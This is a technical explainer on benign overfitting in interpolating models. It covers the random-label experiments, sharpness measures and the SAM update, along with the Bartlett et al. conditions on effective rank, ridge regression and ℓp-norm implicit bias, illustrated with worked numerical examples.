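# Benign overfitting and how sharpness-aware training changes when interpolating models generalise

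## Interpolation, benign overfitting and sharpness

Benign overfitting is the ability of some machine-learning models to match every label in their training data, including wrong ones, and still predict almost as well as possible on new data. The training data consists of examples that each pair an input (a photograph, say) with a label ("cat"). Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Modern neural networks often have far more weights than training examples and commonly match every label, yet many of them predict well. Statisticians had long expected a model with enough freedom to match every label to fit random quirks of its training data and predict poorly on new data. They called this overfitting and limited the size of their models to avoid it. Some authors, including Sterkenburg,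 Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, prefer the name "benign interpolation" because "overfitting" already implies harm.

Whether a perfect fit harms generalisation depends on the data and on which of the many perfect fits training reaches. Different training rules reach different fits. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Google researchers proposed in 2020, is designed to find flat ones.

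### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the puzzle famous with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained an image network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. With the true labels and no added safeguards against overfitting, the network correctly classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network with the same settings. It again classified every training image according to its label, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level. When they randomised only some of the labels, the network still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

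Older theory explains good prediction by bounding the gap between training and test error, using measures of how much the model could fit. One of these, Rademacher complexity, is roughly how well, on average, a class of models can match labels drawn by coin flip. For networks that fit random labels it is close to its maximum of 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any test error. Uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result of training, can't explain good prediction either. It doesn't depend on the labels, so it has the same value for the network that scores 86% and the one that scores 10%.

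Noisy labels make the difficulty clearer. If 10% of labels are wrong in both the training and test data, even the best possible predictor disagrees with 10% of test labels. A model with zero training error therefore has a gap of at least 10 points between its training and test error, however many examples it has seen, and no valid bound on the gap can be lower. Sterkenburg and colleagues give this argument in general form and add that it refutes none of the old theorems. The theorems guarantee good prediction when their conditions hold, and here the conditions fail.

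*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that another family of bounds, PAC-Bayes, can account for benign overfitting because these bounds take into account a model class's prior preference for some solutions over others, instead of counting everything it could fit. This may well be right, but researchers still have to find out which perfect fits are harmless, and on which data.

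### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels; for a classifier, this means zero training error. Its excess risk is its test error minus the error of the best possible predictor of the kind considered. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) sort learning methods by what happens to the excess risk as the number of training examples grows. Overfitting is benign if the excess risk goes to zero, tempered if it settles at a positive constant, and catastrophic if the model ends up no better than guessing or, in regression (predicting a number), if the error grows without limit.

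One formula gives an example of each. In a regression problem where every input consists of d independent standard normal numbers and every label is pure noise with variance σ², the best prediction is always zero. A linear model with more weights than examples can still match all n labels. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives the exact expected error of the perfect fit with the smallest weights. In this problem, that fit has an excess risk of σ²·n/(d − n − 1), provided d is at least n + 2. The table gives the excess risk in units of σ² for three ways d might grow with n.

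| Examples n | Benign: d = n² + n + 1 | Tempered: d = 2n + 1 | Catastrophic: d = n + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |

When the input dimension d is much larger than the number of training examples n, any two inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the model can fit each noisy label with a small weight change along that example's own direction. A new input hardly overlaps with these directions, so the fitted noise has little effect on its prediction. When d barely exceeds n, there are almost no spare directions, and fitting the noise takes large weights whose effects cancel on the training inputs but not on new ones. Test error therefore peaks near d = n and falls again as d grows, a pattern called double descent.

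The error in the benign column is higher if the labels also contain a real linear signal with weight vector β, because the formula gains a term ‖β‖²(1 − n/d). With 100 examples and 10,101 dimensions, 99% of the signal goes unlearned, since the smallest-norm fit spreads it over the same directions as the noise. For overfitting to be benign when there is a signal to learn, the directions must have unequal variance, with a few strong ones for the signal and many weak ones for the noise. The number of directions with comparable variance is called the effective rank.

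The nearest-neighbour rule is a tempered case in classification. It gives a new input the label of the closest training example, and it interpolates because each training example is its own nearest neighbour. Suppose two classes are cleanly separated and a fraction δ = 10% of the training labels are flipped. With plenty of data, the nearest neighbour belongs to the right class, but its label is wrong 10% of the time. The rule therefore errs on 10% of correctly labelled test points, while the best classifier makes no errors. If 10% of the test labels are also flipped, the rule errs whenever exactly one of the two labels is wrong, which happens 18% of the time, and the best classifier errs 10% of the time. The excess risk is 10 percentage points with clean test labels and 8 with noisy ones, and more data changes neither figure.

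In the table d grows with n, and most proofs of benign overfitting also need the dimension to be much larger than the sample size. Mallinar and colleagues instead hold the task fixed while n grows. They study kernel regression, which is equivalent to linear regression on a very large set of derived features. If the variance of the i-th feature falls off as i^(−α), with α above 1, they find that the test error of the perfect fit settles at ασ². With α = 1.5, the excess risk therefore settles at half the noise variance. In their experiments, image networks trained to interpolation were also tempered. The same networks came close to benign behaviour when training stopped early, before they had fitted the wrong labels.

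Harmful overfitting, as the term is used in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026), means that the excess risk stays above some fixed positive constant however large n becomes. It includes both tempered and catastrophic overfitting. For a given training rule, the boundary is the condition on the data and the sample size that separates benign from harmful overfitting.

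### Many perfect fits

The boundary depends on the training rule because a model with more weights than examples can fit the training data perfectly in many ways. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its only training example is the input (2, 1) with label 5. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit it perfectly, including (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (0, 5). For a new input (1, 3), these three fits predict 5, 2.5 and 15, and the training example doesn't determine which is right.

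Gradient descent, the standard training rule, repeatedly moves the weights a short way against the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. With the loss ½(2w₁ + w₂ − 5)², the gradient always points along (2, 1) or directly opposite. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size η of 0.1, the weights go to (1, 0.5), then to (1.5, 0.75), and each further step halves the remaining distance to (2, 1). Of all the perfect fits, (2, 1) has the smallest Euclidean length, and it is called the minimum-norm interpolator. The loss has no term that favours small weights. Gradient descent reaches this solution because it starts at the origin and every step stays on the line through the origin and (2, 1). A start at (1, −2) would have led to the longer solution (3, −1).

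An optimiser's implicit bias is its tendency to reach one particular perfect fit among many, even though the loss does not favour that fit. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) stresses that changing the algorithm, or even one of its settings, can change this bias. For instance, a rule that kept the sum of the absolute weights small would arrive at (2.5, 0). In classification, the usual losses never reach zero, so the weights grow without end, but their direction settles. For a linear model on data that a flat surface can separate, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier, the separator farthest from its nearest training point, as *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) recounts.

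The fit that gradient descent finds depends on the units of the inputs, because the units determine which fit is smallest. If the second input is recorded on a scale ten times finer, the training input becomes (2, 10) and the new one (1, 30), and the minimum-norm fit predicts 14.5 instead of 5. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, show the same effect when they fit curves with polynomials: the scale of each polynomial determines how heavily gradient descent relies on it. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more broadly that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model with good prediction. Karhadkar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the data and for a certain range of smoothness measures, the smoothest perfect fit to noisy data in a fixed dimension overfits harmfully. A preference for small or smooth fits therefore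 helps on some data but not all, and the task is to find out which.

### Sharpness

Perfect fits can also differ in flatness. The training loss L(w) is a function of the weights w, and in large models the perfect fits tend to form connected regions of zero loss. Sharpness measures how fast the loss rises when the weights move slightly away from a given point, so a flat solution has low sharpness.

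At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so a small move ε away from the weights w raises the loss by about ½εᵀHε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along its principal directions, and the largest is the curvature in the steepest direction. Dividing the trace of H (the sum of its eigenvalues) by the number of weights gives the average curvature over all directions. Sharpness can also be measured without derivatives, as the largest rise in loss within a distance ρ of w. At a minimum, for small ρ, this rise is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue.

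Measures of sharpness can rank two solutions in opposite orders. Suppose a model has four weights, and the loss has curvatures 10, 1, 1 and 1 at one solution and 4, 4, 4 and 4 at another. The second solution is flatter by the largest eigenvalue (4 against 10), and its loss rises by at most 0.02 within a radius of ρ = 0.1, compared with 0.05 for the first. But the first is flatter by the trace (13 against 16).

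Sharpness can also change while the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose a model multiplies its input by the product of two weights, a·b, with loss ½(ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) define the same function, but the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, which equals a² + b² wherever ab = 1, is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, therefore use adaptive sharpness, which scales each weight's perturbation by the weight's size and is 2 for both pairs.

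### The SAM update

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed to minimise the highest loss within distance ρ of the weights, instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Finding that highest point exactly at every step would cost too much. They approximate it by the point a distance ρ straight up the gradient, and they drop the second-derivative terms that a full calculation would include. What remains is a rule in two steps:

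ε = ρ · ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

w ← w − η · ∇L(w + ε)

The first line computes a short uphill move of length ρ. The second computes the gradient at the uphill point and uses it to update the original weights. In practice both gradients come from a small random batch of examples, and each update takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

A two-variable loss shows what the detour does. Let L(u, v) = ½(1 + u²)v². Every point with v = 0 is a perfect fit, and the curvature in the v direction there is 1 + u², so these minima are flattest at u = 0. Training starts at u = 1, v = 0.1, with ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.1.

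1. The gradient is (uv², (1 + u²)v) = (0.01, 0.2), and its length is about 0.2.
2. The uphill move is ε ≈ (0.005, 0.1), which leads to the point (1.005, 0.2).
3. The gradient there is about (0.040, 0.402).
4. SAM subtracts a tenth of this from the starting point and arrives at (0.996, 0.060).

Ordinary gradient descent would have moved to (0.999, 0.080). Both rules descend towards the valley floor, but SAM has moved four times as far along the valley, towards its flat part. The difference grows with time, because under gradient descent u changes less at each step as v shrinks, and u settles near 0.997. SAM always takes its gradient about 0.1 up the valley wall, so u keeps shrinking by a little over a tenth of a percent per step.

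Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, prove a general result for a small learning rate η and perturbation radius ρ, assuming that the perfect fits form a smooth connected surface. SAM drifts towards fits where the Hessian of the loss has a small largest eigenvalue if it uses all the training data at every step, and towards fits where the Hessian has a small trace if it uses one example per step.

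### The flatness argument

The usual case for SAM puts these pieces together. The idea behind it goes back at least to work by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997, which *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) names as part of the motivation for SAM. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Among weights that fit the training data, flat solutions predict better on new data than sharp ones.
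2. SAM reaches flatter solutions than ordinary gradient training does.
3. Therefore models trained with SAM predict better on new data.

Supporters of premise 1 argue that the test loss is a slightly displaced copy of the training loss, and that a displacement changes the loss less where it is flat than where it is steep. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) summarises another argument, based on description length, that the weights at a flat minimum can be written with fewer digits without losing anything, so the model is in that sense simpler. Foret and colleagues also prove, under technical conditions, that the test loss is at most the highest training loss within distance ρ plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to ρ. The support for premise 2 comes from the design of the update and from results like those of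 Wen, Ma and Li. The lower test errors that Foret and colleagues measured with SAM on image benchmarks support the conclusion directly, and would do so even if the improvement had nothing to do with flatness.

Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of Premise 1. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness and test error are closely correlated. The weak one is that the models with the lowest sharpness predict well, though some sharp models may too. If SAM reaches the flattest fits of all, the weak hypothesis is enough to show that its models predict well. If SAM only reaches somewhat flatter fits than gradient descent, that conclusion needs something close to the strong hypothesis. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, separate the question of whether all of the flattest fits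 predict well from whether algorithms that reduce sharpness produce models that do. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, likewise treat an arbitrary flat minimum and the one that an algorithm reaches as separate problems.

The argument also relies on the assumption, usually unstated, that both premises concern the same kind of sharpness. When a fraction δ of the training labels is wrong, every interpolating solution, flat or sharp, reproduces all of the wrong labels. Premise 1 must then mean that fitting those labels does less harm to flatter solutions' predictions on other inputs.

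## Linear regression: when the smallest-norm fit is harmless

For linear regression, theory gives a nearly complete answer to when a perfect fit to noisy labels does no harm. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) proves upper and lower bounds on the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator, and the parts of the bounds that concern label noise agree up to constant factors. The bounds turn the rough requirement of a few strong directions for the signal and many weak ones for the noise into conditions on the data's variances along those directions.

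### The fit that gradient descent reaches

Each input x is a list of d numbers with mean zero. Its label is xᵀβ plus noise of variance σ², where β holds the true weights. The numbers in x may be correlated, but rotating the coordinates removes the correlations. These rotated coordinates are the theory's "directions". Their variances, in descending order λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, …, are the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix. Bartlett and colleagues also assume that the rotated coordinates are independent and that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution.

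If a model uses the weights w instead of β, its excess risk is

λ₁(w₁ − β₁)² + λ₂(w₂ − β₂)² + λ₃(w₃ − β₃)² + …

An error in one weight increases prediction error in proportion to how much the inputs vary along that weight's direction. A model can therefore have errors in many weights and still predict well if the inputs barely vary along those directions.

Let the training inputs form the rows of a matrix X and the labels a vector y. As with a single example, gradient descent from zero always keeps the weights equal to a weighted sum of the training inputs. Any other perfect fit differs from the one it reaches by a vector v that changes no training prediction. This means v is perpendicular to every training input, and hence to the fit itself, so by Pythagoras adding it makes the weights longer. Gradient descent therefore converges to the minimum-norm interpolator, ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. *Surprises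 in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves this for every step size up to one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX. Optimisers biased towards a different norm reach different solutions, for which the conditions below also change.

### Counting directions: r_k, R_k and k*

To illustrate the definitions, suppose there are n = 1,000 training examples, and the inputs have variance 1 in each of ten directions and variance 0.00001 in each of a million others. The ten strong directions have a total variance of 10, and so do the million weak ones.

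Call the directions after the k-th the tail, and write T_k for their total variance, λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …. Bartlett and colleagues measure the effective rank of the tail in two ways:

r_k = T_k / λₖ₊₁

R_k = T_k² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If the tail consists of m directions with equal variance, r_k and R_k both equal m. If the variances are unequal, r_k and R_k differ, and both are smaller than the number of directions. For variances of 1, ½ and ½, r_0 is 2 and R_0 is about 2.7. R_k is always at least r_k and at most r_k².

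The split point k* is the smallest k for which r_k, the effective rank after removing the k strongest directions, is at least bn, where n is the number of examples. The constant b is above 1 and depends on the shape of the input distribution, and the paper gives no value for it. In the numerical example, r_0 is 20, and removing each of the first nine strong directions lowers the effective rank by one, to r_9 = 11. Removing the tenth leaves only the weak directions, and the effective rank jumps to r_10 = 10/0.00001 = 1,000,000. So k* is 10 for any b up to 1,000.

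### The risk bounds

The theorem has two cases. If k* exceeds a certain constant fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ², and overfitting is harmful. Otherwise, with high probability and for normally distributed noise, the excess risk is at most a constant times

‖β‖²λ₁ · max(√(r_0/n), r_0/n) + σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*)

apart from a dependence on how much confidence one asks for. The expected excess risk is also at least a constant times σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*), so no better analysis could remove the noise part.

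The ratio k*/n measures the test error that label noise adds in the strong directions, and n/R_k* measures the error from the noise that the fit absorbs in the tail. The ratio r_0/n bounds how much of the signal β the fit distorts or misses. If all three go to zero as n grows, overfitting is benign.

The table gives the ratios for the example and for a second data set whose tail has the same total variance spread over only 2,000 directions.

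| | Tail of 1,000,000 directions | Tail of 2,000 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each tail direction | 0.00001 | 0.005 |
| Total tail variance | 10 | 10 |
| R_k at k = 10 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Noise in the strong directions, k/n | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Noise hidden in the tail, n/R_k | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Signal ratio, r_0/n | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The noise terms add up to 0.011σ² with the long tail. With the short tail, the tail term alone is 0.5σ², although both models have more weights than examples and fit every label. If b is greater than 2, no k meets the condition for k* with the short tail, so the theorem's harmful case applies.

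These figures leave out constants, so they show only orders of magnitude. Applying Belkin and colleagues' formula for equal variances, σ²·n/(d − n − 1), to the tails alone gives a rough check. The result is 0.001σ² for a million directions, the same as n/R_k, and about 1.0σ² for 2,000 directions, twice n/R_k.

### How the noise disappears

The tail parts of the training inputs explain why the noise does so little harm. In the example with the long tail, the tail part of each input has a squared length of about 10, the total tail variance. The dot product of two different tail parts is typically only about 0.01, the square root of the sum of the squared variances. The inputs are almost perpendicular to one another in the tail, and this lets the fit match each label separately:

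1. Suppose the noise in the label of training example j is ε.
2. Add ε/10 times the tail part of input j to the weights. The prediction on example j changes by about ε, as it must.
3. The prediction on any other input, whether from the training set or new, changes by about 0.01/10 · ε, or a thousandth of ε.
4. All 1,000 training examples make such changes, with random signs, so their variances add. On a new input the total variance is 1,000 × 0.001² × σ² = 0.001σ².

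In symbols, the last line is n(λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)σ²/T_k², which is σ²·n/R_k.

The argument ignores the small disturbances that the examples cause one another, and Bartlett and colleagues show when this is safe. Once r_k is at least bn, all eigenvalues of the n × n matrix of dot products between the examples' tail parts are, with high probability, within a constant factor of T_k, so the matrix behaves roughly like T_k times the identity. For normal inputs, random-matrix theory puts the eigenvalues between about 9.4 and 10.6 for the long tail, and between about 0.9 and 29 for the short tail. In the short tail, a typical dot product is only 0.22 against a squared length of 10, but each example is disturbed by 999 others and the effects add up. The fit needs much larger weights to cancel them, as it does when d barely exceeds n.

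It remains to explain what happens in the ten strong directions. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, divide the fit into two steps. First fix the weights u on the strong directions. Whatever error they leave on the training labels, the tail must make up, and the shortest tail weights that do so have a squared length of about (sum of squared errors)/T, where T is the total tail variance. The minimum-norm interpolator therefore chooses u to minimise approximately

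‖u‖² + (sum of squared errors of u)/T

This is ordinary regression on ten inputs with a mild penalty on large weights. Averaging over the 1,000 examples leaves each of the ten weights with an error of about σ²/1,000, and these errors add up to the k*/n term. The penalty shrinks each strong weight by a factor of about n/(n + T) = 1,000/1,010, so the fit loses about 1% of that signal.

Barzilai and Shamir show that when the signal lies entirely in the strong directions and the m tail directions have equal variance, T must be much smaller than n, and n much smaller than m, for the fit to be harmless. The number of strong directions must also be small relative to n. The long-tailed example meets the conditions on T, n and m, with T = 10, n = 1,000 and m = 1,000,000. The short-tailed example does not, because n = 1,000 is half of m = 2,000.

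The smallest-norm fit can be harmless even when the inputs are not normally distributed. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (Shang, 2021) gives a sufficient condition, also based on R_k, for heavy-tailed inputs, which take extreme values much more often than normal inputs do.

### What happens to the signal

The fit is a weighted sum of the n training inputs, so it cannot contain any part of β that is perpendicular to all of them. The training inputs have no variance along this missing part. If the sample variances are close to the true ones, new inputs also vary little along it, so missing it adds little prediction error. How close they are depends on r_0/n, which is why this ratio appears in the bound.

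The signal condition is less exact than the noise conditions. Bartlett and colleagues show that it is nearly necessary in the worst case. If r_0 exceeds a constant times n·log(1 + r_0), then for any given length there is a β of that length for which the excess risk is at least a constant times ‖β‖²λ₁ with probability at least a quarter. Their proof uses normal inputs and noise of variance ‖β‖²λ₁.

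For most β the bound is too pessimistic. In the long-tailed example it allows a signal error of √0.02, or 0.14‖β‖². Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, found a sharper expression that treats the two parts of β separately:

- The part of β in the tail goes almost wholly into the error, because the fit barely learns it. Its cost is the sum of λᵢβᵢ² over the tail.
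- Each strong direction costs (T_k/n)²·βᵢ²/λᵢ.

If β lies entirely in the strong directions, this gives (10/1,000)²‖β‖² = 0.0001‖β‖², which agrees with the 1% shrinkage above. If β lies entirely in the tail, the error is about that of a model that always predicts zero. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, accordingly list four quantities that must vanish for Euclidean-norm interpolation to be benign: the two noise terms, the signal in the tail, and a measure of the signal lost in the strong directions.

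### Which spectra are benign

The conditions are in tension. If λ₁ = 1, the total variance must be small compared with n for r_0/n to vanish. But for the noise terms to vanish, the tail variances must decrease slowly enough that many directions have comparable variance, which makes the total variance large.

Bartlett and colleagues first consider inputs with infinitely many directions and a spectrum that stays fixed as n grows. For eigenvalues λ_k = k^(−α)·ln^(−β′)(k + 1), they prove that overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β′ > 1.

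If α is greater than 1, r_k grows only in proportion to k, so k* grows in proportion to n and the noise in the strong directions never averages out. This fits the result of Mallinar and colleagues for kernel regression, where the excess risk under such a spectrum converges to (α − 1)σ², which vanishes only as α approaches 1. If α is less than 1, the total variance is infinite. Even in the benign case, k*/n shrinks only like 1/ln n, because r_k grows like k·ln k. Going from a thousand examples to a million therefore only halves k*/n.

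Overfitting is benign for a wider range of spectra if the spectrum may change with n. With λ_k = k^(−(1 + a)), it is benign if a goes to zero more slowly than 1/n, and the noise part of the excess risk is then of the same order as a. The eigenvalues can decay even more slowly if the dimension d is finite but grows with n. If λ_k = k^(−½) for the first d directions and zero beyond them, overfitting is benign whenever d grows faster than n and more slowly than n².

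Their most instructive example starts from a spectrum that decays exponentially, on which interpolation is harmful, and adds the same small variance ε to each of d directions. Overfitting becomes benign under two conditions:

- d must grow faster than n.
- The total added variance εd must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small.

εd has a lower limit because every direction whose original variance stands out above the added floor counts as strong. With exponential decay, the number of strong directions is proportional to ln(n/(εd)), which is about 5 when n is 1,000 and εd is 10. If εd were as small as n·e^(−n), there would be about n strong directions, and each would add σ²/n to the error. In the paper, the noise part of the excess risk is of order ln(n/(εd))/n + n/d, plus at most 1/n. With n = 1,000, εd = 10 and d equal to a million, this is roughly 0.006σ² before constants.

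A little isotropic variance (equal in every direction) is enough for benign overfitting when the dimension is finite but growing, whereas in a fixed infinite-dimensional space the variance must decay across directions at a very particular rate. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting typically occurs in the finite-dimensional case.

Kernel regression shows a similar pattern. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) recounts that, in a fixed input dimension, smooth kernels cannot overfit benignly, but "spiky-smooth" kernels, which have very large derivatives, can. The spikes probably serve the same purpose as the small isotropic variance in linear regression, since they let the fit match each noisy label in a narrow region without disturbing predictions elsewhere.

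### Ridge regression

Ridge regression minimises the summed squared training error plus a penalty κ‖w‖². With a positive κ, the solution does not fit the labels exactly, and as κ goes to zero it approaches the minimum-norm interpolator. Textbooks recommend a substantial penalty for large models. Tsigler and Bartlett studied when a tiny penalty, or none, is enough.

Their upper bounds for ridge regression have the same form as those above, except that κ + T_k replaces T_k. The noise part is

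σ²(k/n + n(λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)/(κ + T_k)²)

and the cost of each strong direction is ((κ + T_k)/n)²·βᵢ²/λᵢ. The penalty and the total tail variance enter only as a sum. A long tail is in effect a built-in ridge penalty, as the two-step argument already suggested, and a set penalty can replace a tail that is too weak.

Suppose λᵢ = e^(−0.1i) and n = 1,000. The effective rank r_k is then about 10.5 for every k, and the minimum-norm interpolator overfits harmfully. A penalty of 0.045, small compared with the total variance of about 9.5, reduces the error from noise to roughly 0.11σ². Tsigler and Bartlett show that, if the decay slows as n grows, a penalty of order n·e^(−n^(1/3)) drives the error to zero. For rapidly decaying spectra, the required penalty can therefore be exponentially small, but not zero.

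When the tail is long enough for T_k to be a large multiple of nλₖ₊₁, a positive penalty smaller than T_k changes the bounds only by a constant factor. If the tail is longer still, a negative penalty, which rewards large weights, can do better than no penalty. In the long-tailed example, T is 10, and a penalty of about −6.8 reduces the effective penalty to 3.2. This cuts the signal error from 0.0001‖β‖² to 0.00001‖β‖² but raises the noise part from 0.011σ² to 0.02σ². The total error falls only if ‖β‖² is more than about 100 times σ², again ignoring constants.

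Tsigler and Bartlett also proved their main upper bound without assuming that the rotated coordinates are independent, though their matching lower bounds require that assumption.

### When the dimension keeps pace with the sample

Hastie and colleagues study a regime in which d and n grow together at a fixed ratio γ = d/n. If all directions have variance 1, the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution converges to

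σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1, and ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1.

Below γ = 1, the model has too few weights to fit noisy labels, and the formula is the one for ordinary least squares. Above γ = 1, the formula is the large-sample limit of the one that Belkin and colleagues derived, including the signal term, and has the same double-descent peak near γ = 1. For any fixed γ above 1, overfitting is tempered rather than benign.

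With a noise variance of 1 and ‖β‖² = 5, the interpolating model beats a constant prediction of zero, whose excess risk is 5, only if γ exceeds 1.25. Its best excess risk is about 3.5, at γ ≈ 1.8, whereas least squares with ten examples per weight has an excess risk of 0.11. If ‖β‖² is no larger than the noise variance, the interpolating model never beats zero. The second descent in this setting is modest, and a well-tuned ridge penalty does better than interpolation at every ratio and every signal strength. In the limit, choosing the penalty by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out examples, does as well as using the best penalty.

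Interpolation can do better when the directions have unequal variance and the signal lines up with the strong ones, as in the long-tailed example. Hastie and colleagues model the d measurements of each input as noisy readings of a few hidden variables, and let β depend only on those variables, so each additional measurement adds information about them. For natural choices of the parameters, the error falls steadily as γ grows above 1, and is lowest in the limit of large γ. At large γ the best ridge penalty goes to zero, so interpolation is as good as any amount of ridge regularisation.

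### Low norm as the explanation

The results so far follow one particular solution through its formula. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, ask whether the low norm alone accounts for its success. They bound the test error of the worst perfect fit whose length is at most B. For normally distributed inputs and B at least ‖β‖, that error is, with high probability, at most

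(1 + a vanishing term) · B² · (total variance)/n

This bound can explain benign overfitting because it covers only models that fit the training data perfectly, unlike bounds that cover every model up to a given size regardless of training error. The factor in front must also approach 1, because the best possible test error is σ² and a bound twice that large would allow an excess risk of σ².

They then show that a short perfect fit exists. If the effective ranks of the tail are large, the minimum-norm interpolator has a length of at most about ‖β‖ + σ√(n/T). Substituting this for B, with T in place of the total variance, gives a test error of at most about

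(σ + ‖β‖√(T/n))²

which goes to σ² when T‖β‖²/n goes to zero. In the long-tailed example the length is at most about ‖β‖ + 10σ, and the bound is (σ + 0.1‖β‖)². For ‖β‖ = σ it allows an excess risk of 0.21σ², far above the sharper estimates. The constants are a further weakness. The proof allows one as large as 66, and with that value the theorem would need more than 43,000 examples before it applied to ten strong directions. Its worth lies in the limit of large n, where it recovers the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues and slightly relaxes them, since only the variance in the tail has to be small compared with n.

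The approach also covers fits that gradient descent does not reach. For a perfect fit whose norm is within 10% of the minimum, the bound limits test error to about 1.21σ², and Koehler and colleagues expect the worst such fit to be about that bad. The norm alone guarantees benign overfitting only if the relative gap to the minimum shrinks to zero. This matters for any training rule, including sharpness-aware minimisation, that lands near the minimum-norm fit without reaching it.

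### What "overparameterised" has to mean

Writers often call a model overparameterised if it has more weights than training examples. Both data sets in the table meet this definition, but the smallest-norm fit is harmless on only one of them. Bartlett and colleagues state the stronger requirement that the number of directions unimportant for prediction must be much larger than the sample size. The variances along these directions must be roughly equal if there are only somewhat more directions than examples, but can be quite uneven if there are vastly more.

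Two extreme cases show how little the number of weights matters by itself. Copying each of 500 features 2,000 times gives a model a million weights, but the inputs still vary in only 500 directions, so the model cannot fit 1,000 noisy labels exactly. A million distinct features with variances 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on allow a perfect fit. But r_k is then only about k + 1, so k* is at least about as large as n, and the noise causes a persistent increase in test error.

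The relevant directions are harder to identify in a neural network. With suitable training, very wide networks behave almost like linear models whose features are the output's derivatives with respect to the weights, and gradient descent then finds a minimum-norm fit in those features. Bartlett and colleagues point out that, as benign overfitting requires, the variances of these features can decay slowly under reasonable assumptions on the data, and the number of features is large but finite. But the features are not a rotation of independent coordinates, so the theorem doesn't apply. Hastie and colleagues analyse a network whose first layer has random weights, and find that for one class of activation functions its limiting error equals that of a linear model with independent features. They add that a network that learns its features during training could behave quite differently.

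## Linear regression when the optimiser favours another norm

The conditions for harmless interpolation in the previous section apply to the minimum-Euclidean-norm fit that gradient descent reaches. Other optimisers reach fits that are small in a different norm, and these can be harmful on a data set where the Euclidean fit is harmless. Barzilai and Shamir prove a condition for benign overfitting that covers a family of norms, and they give an example in which the fit for one of these norms fails badly.

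The family consists of the ℓp norms. The ℓp norm of a weight vector is (|w₁|^p + … + |w_d|^p)^(1/p). For p = 2 this is the Euclidean length, and for p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute weights. As p grows, the weight with the largest absolute value dominates the sum, and the ℓ∞ norm is that absolute value.

### From update rule to norm

Gradient descent from zero fits the earlier training example, with input (2, 1) and label 5, using the weights (2, 1). Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every weight by the same amount η at each step. Both weights therefore stop at 5/3, which gives the smallest possible largest weight among perfect fits. A third rule changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry, here the first, and reaches (2.5, 0), which has the smallest sum of absolute weights among perfect fits.

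All three rules take the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given step length, but they measure that length differently. If length is the largest change to any single weight, the best step changes every weight by the full amount, which is sign descent. If length is the sum of the absolute changes, the best step changes only the weight whose change lowers the loss fastest.

Boosting builds a predictor by repeatedly adding a little more of whichever simple predictor correlates best with the remaining errors. When the simple predictors are fixed in advance, their outputs are the inputs of a linear model, and boosting is the rule that updates one weight at a time, which favours a small ℓ1 norm.

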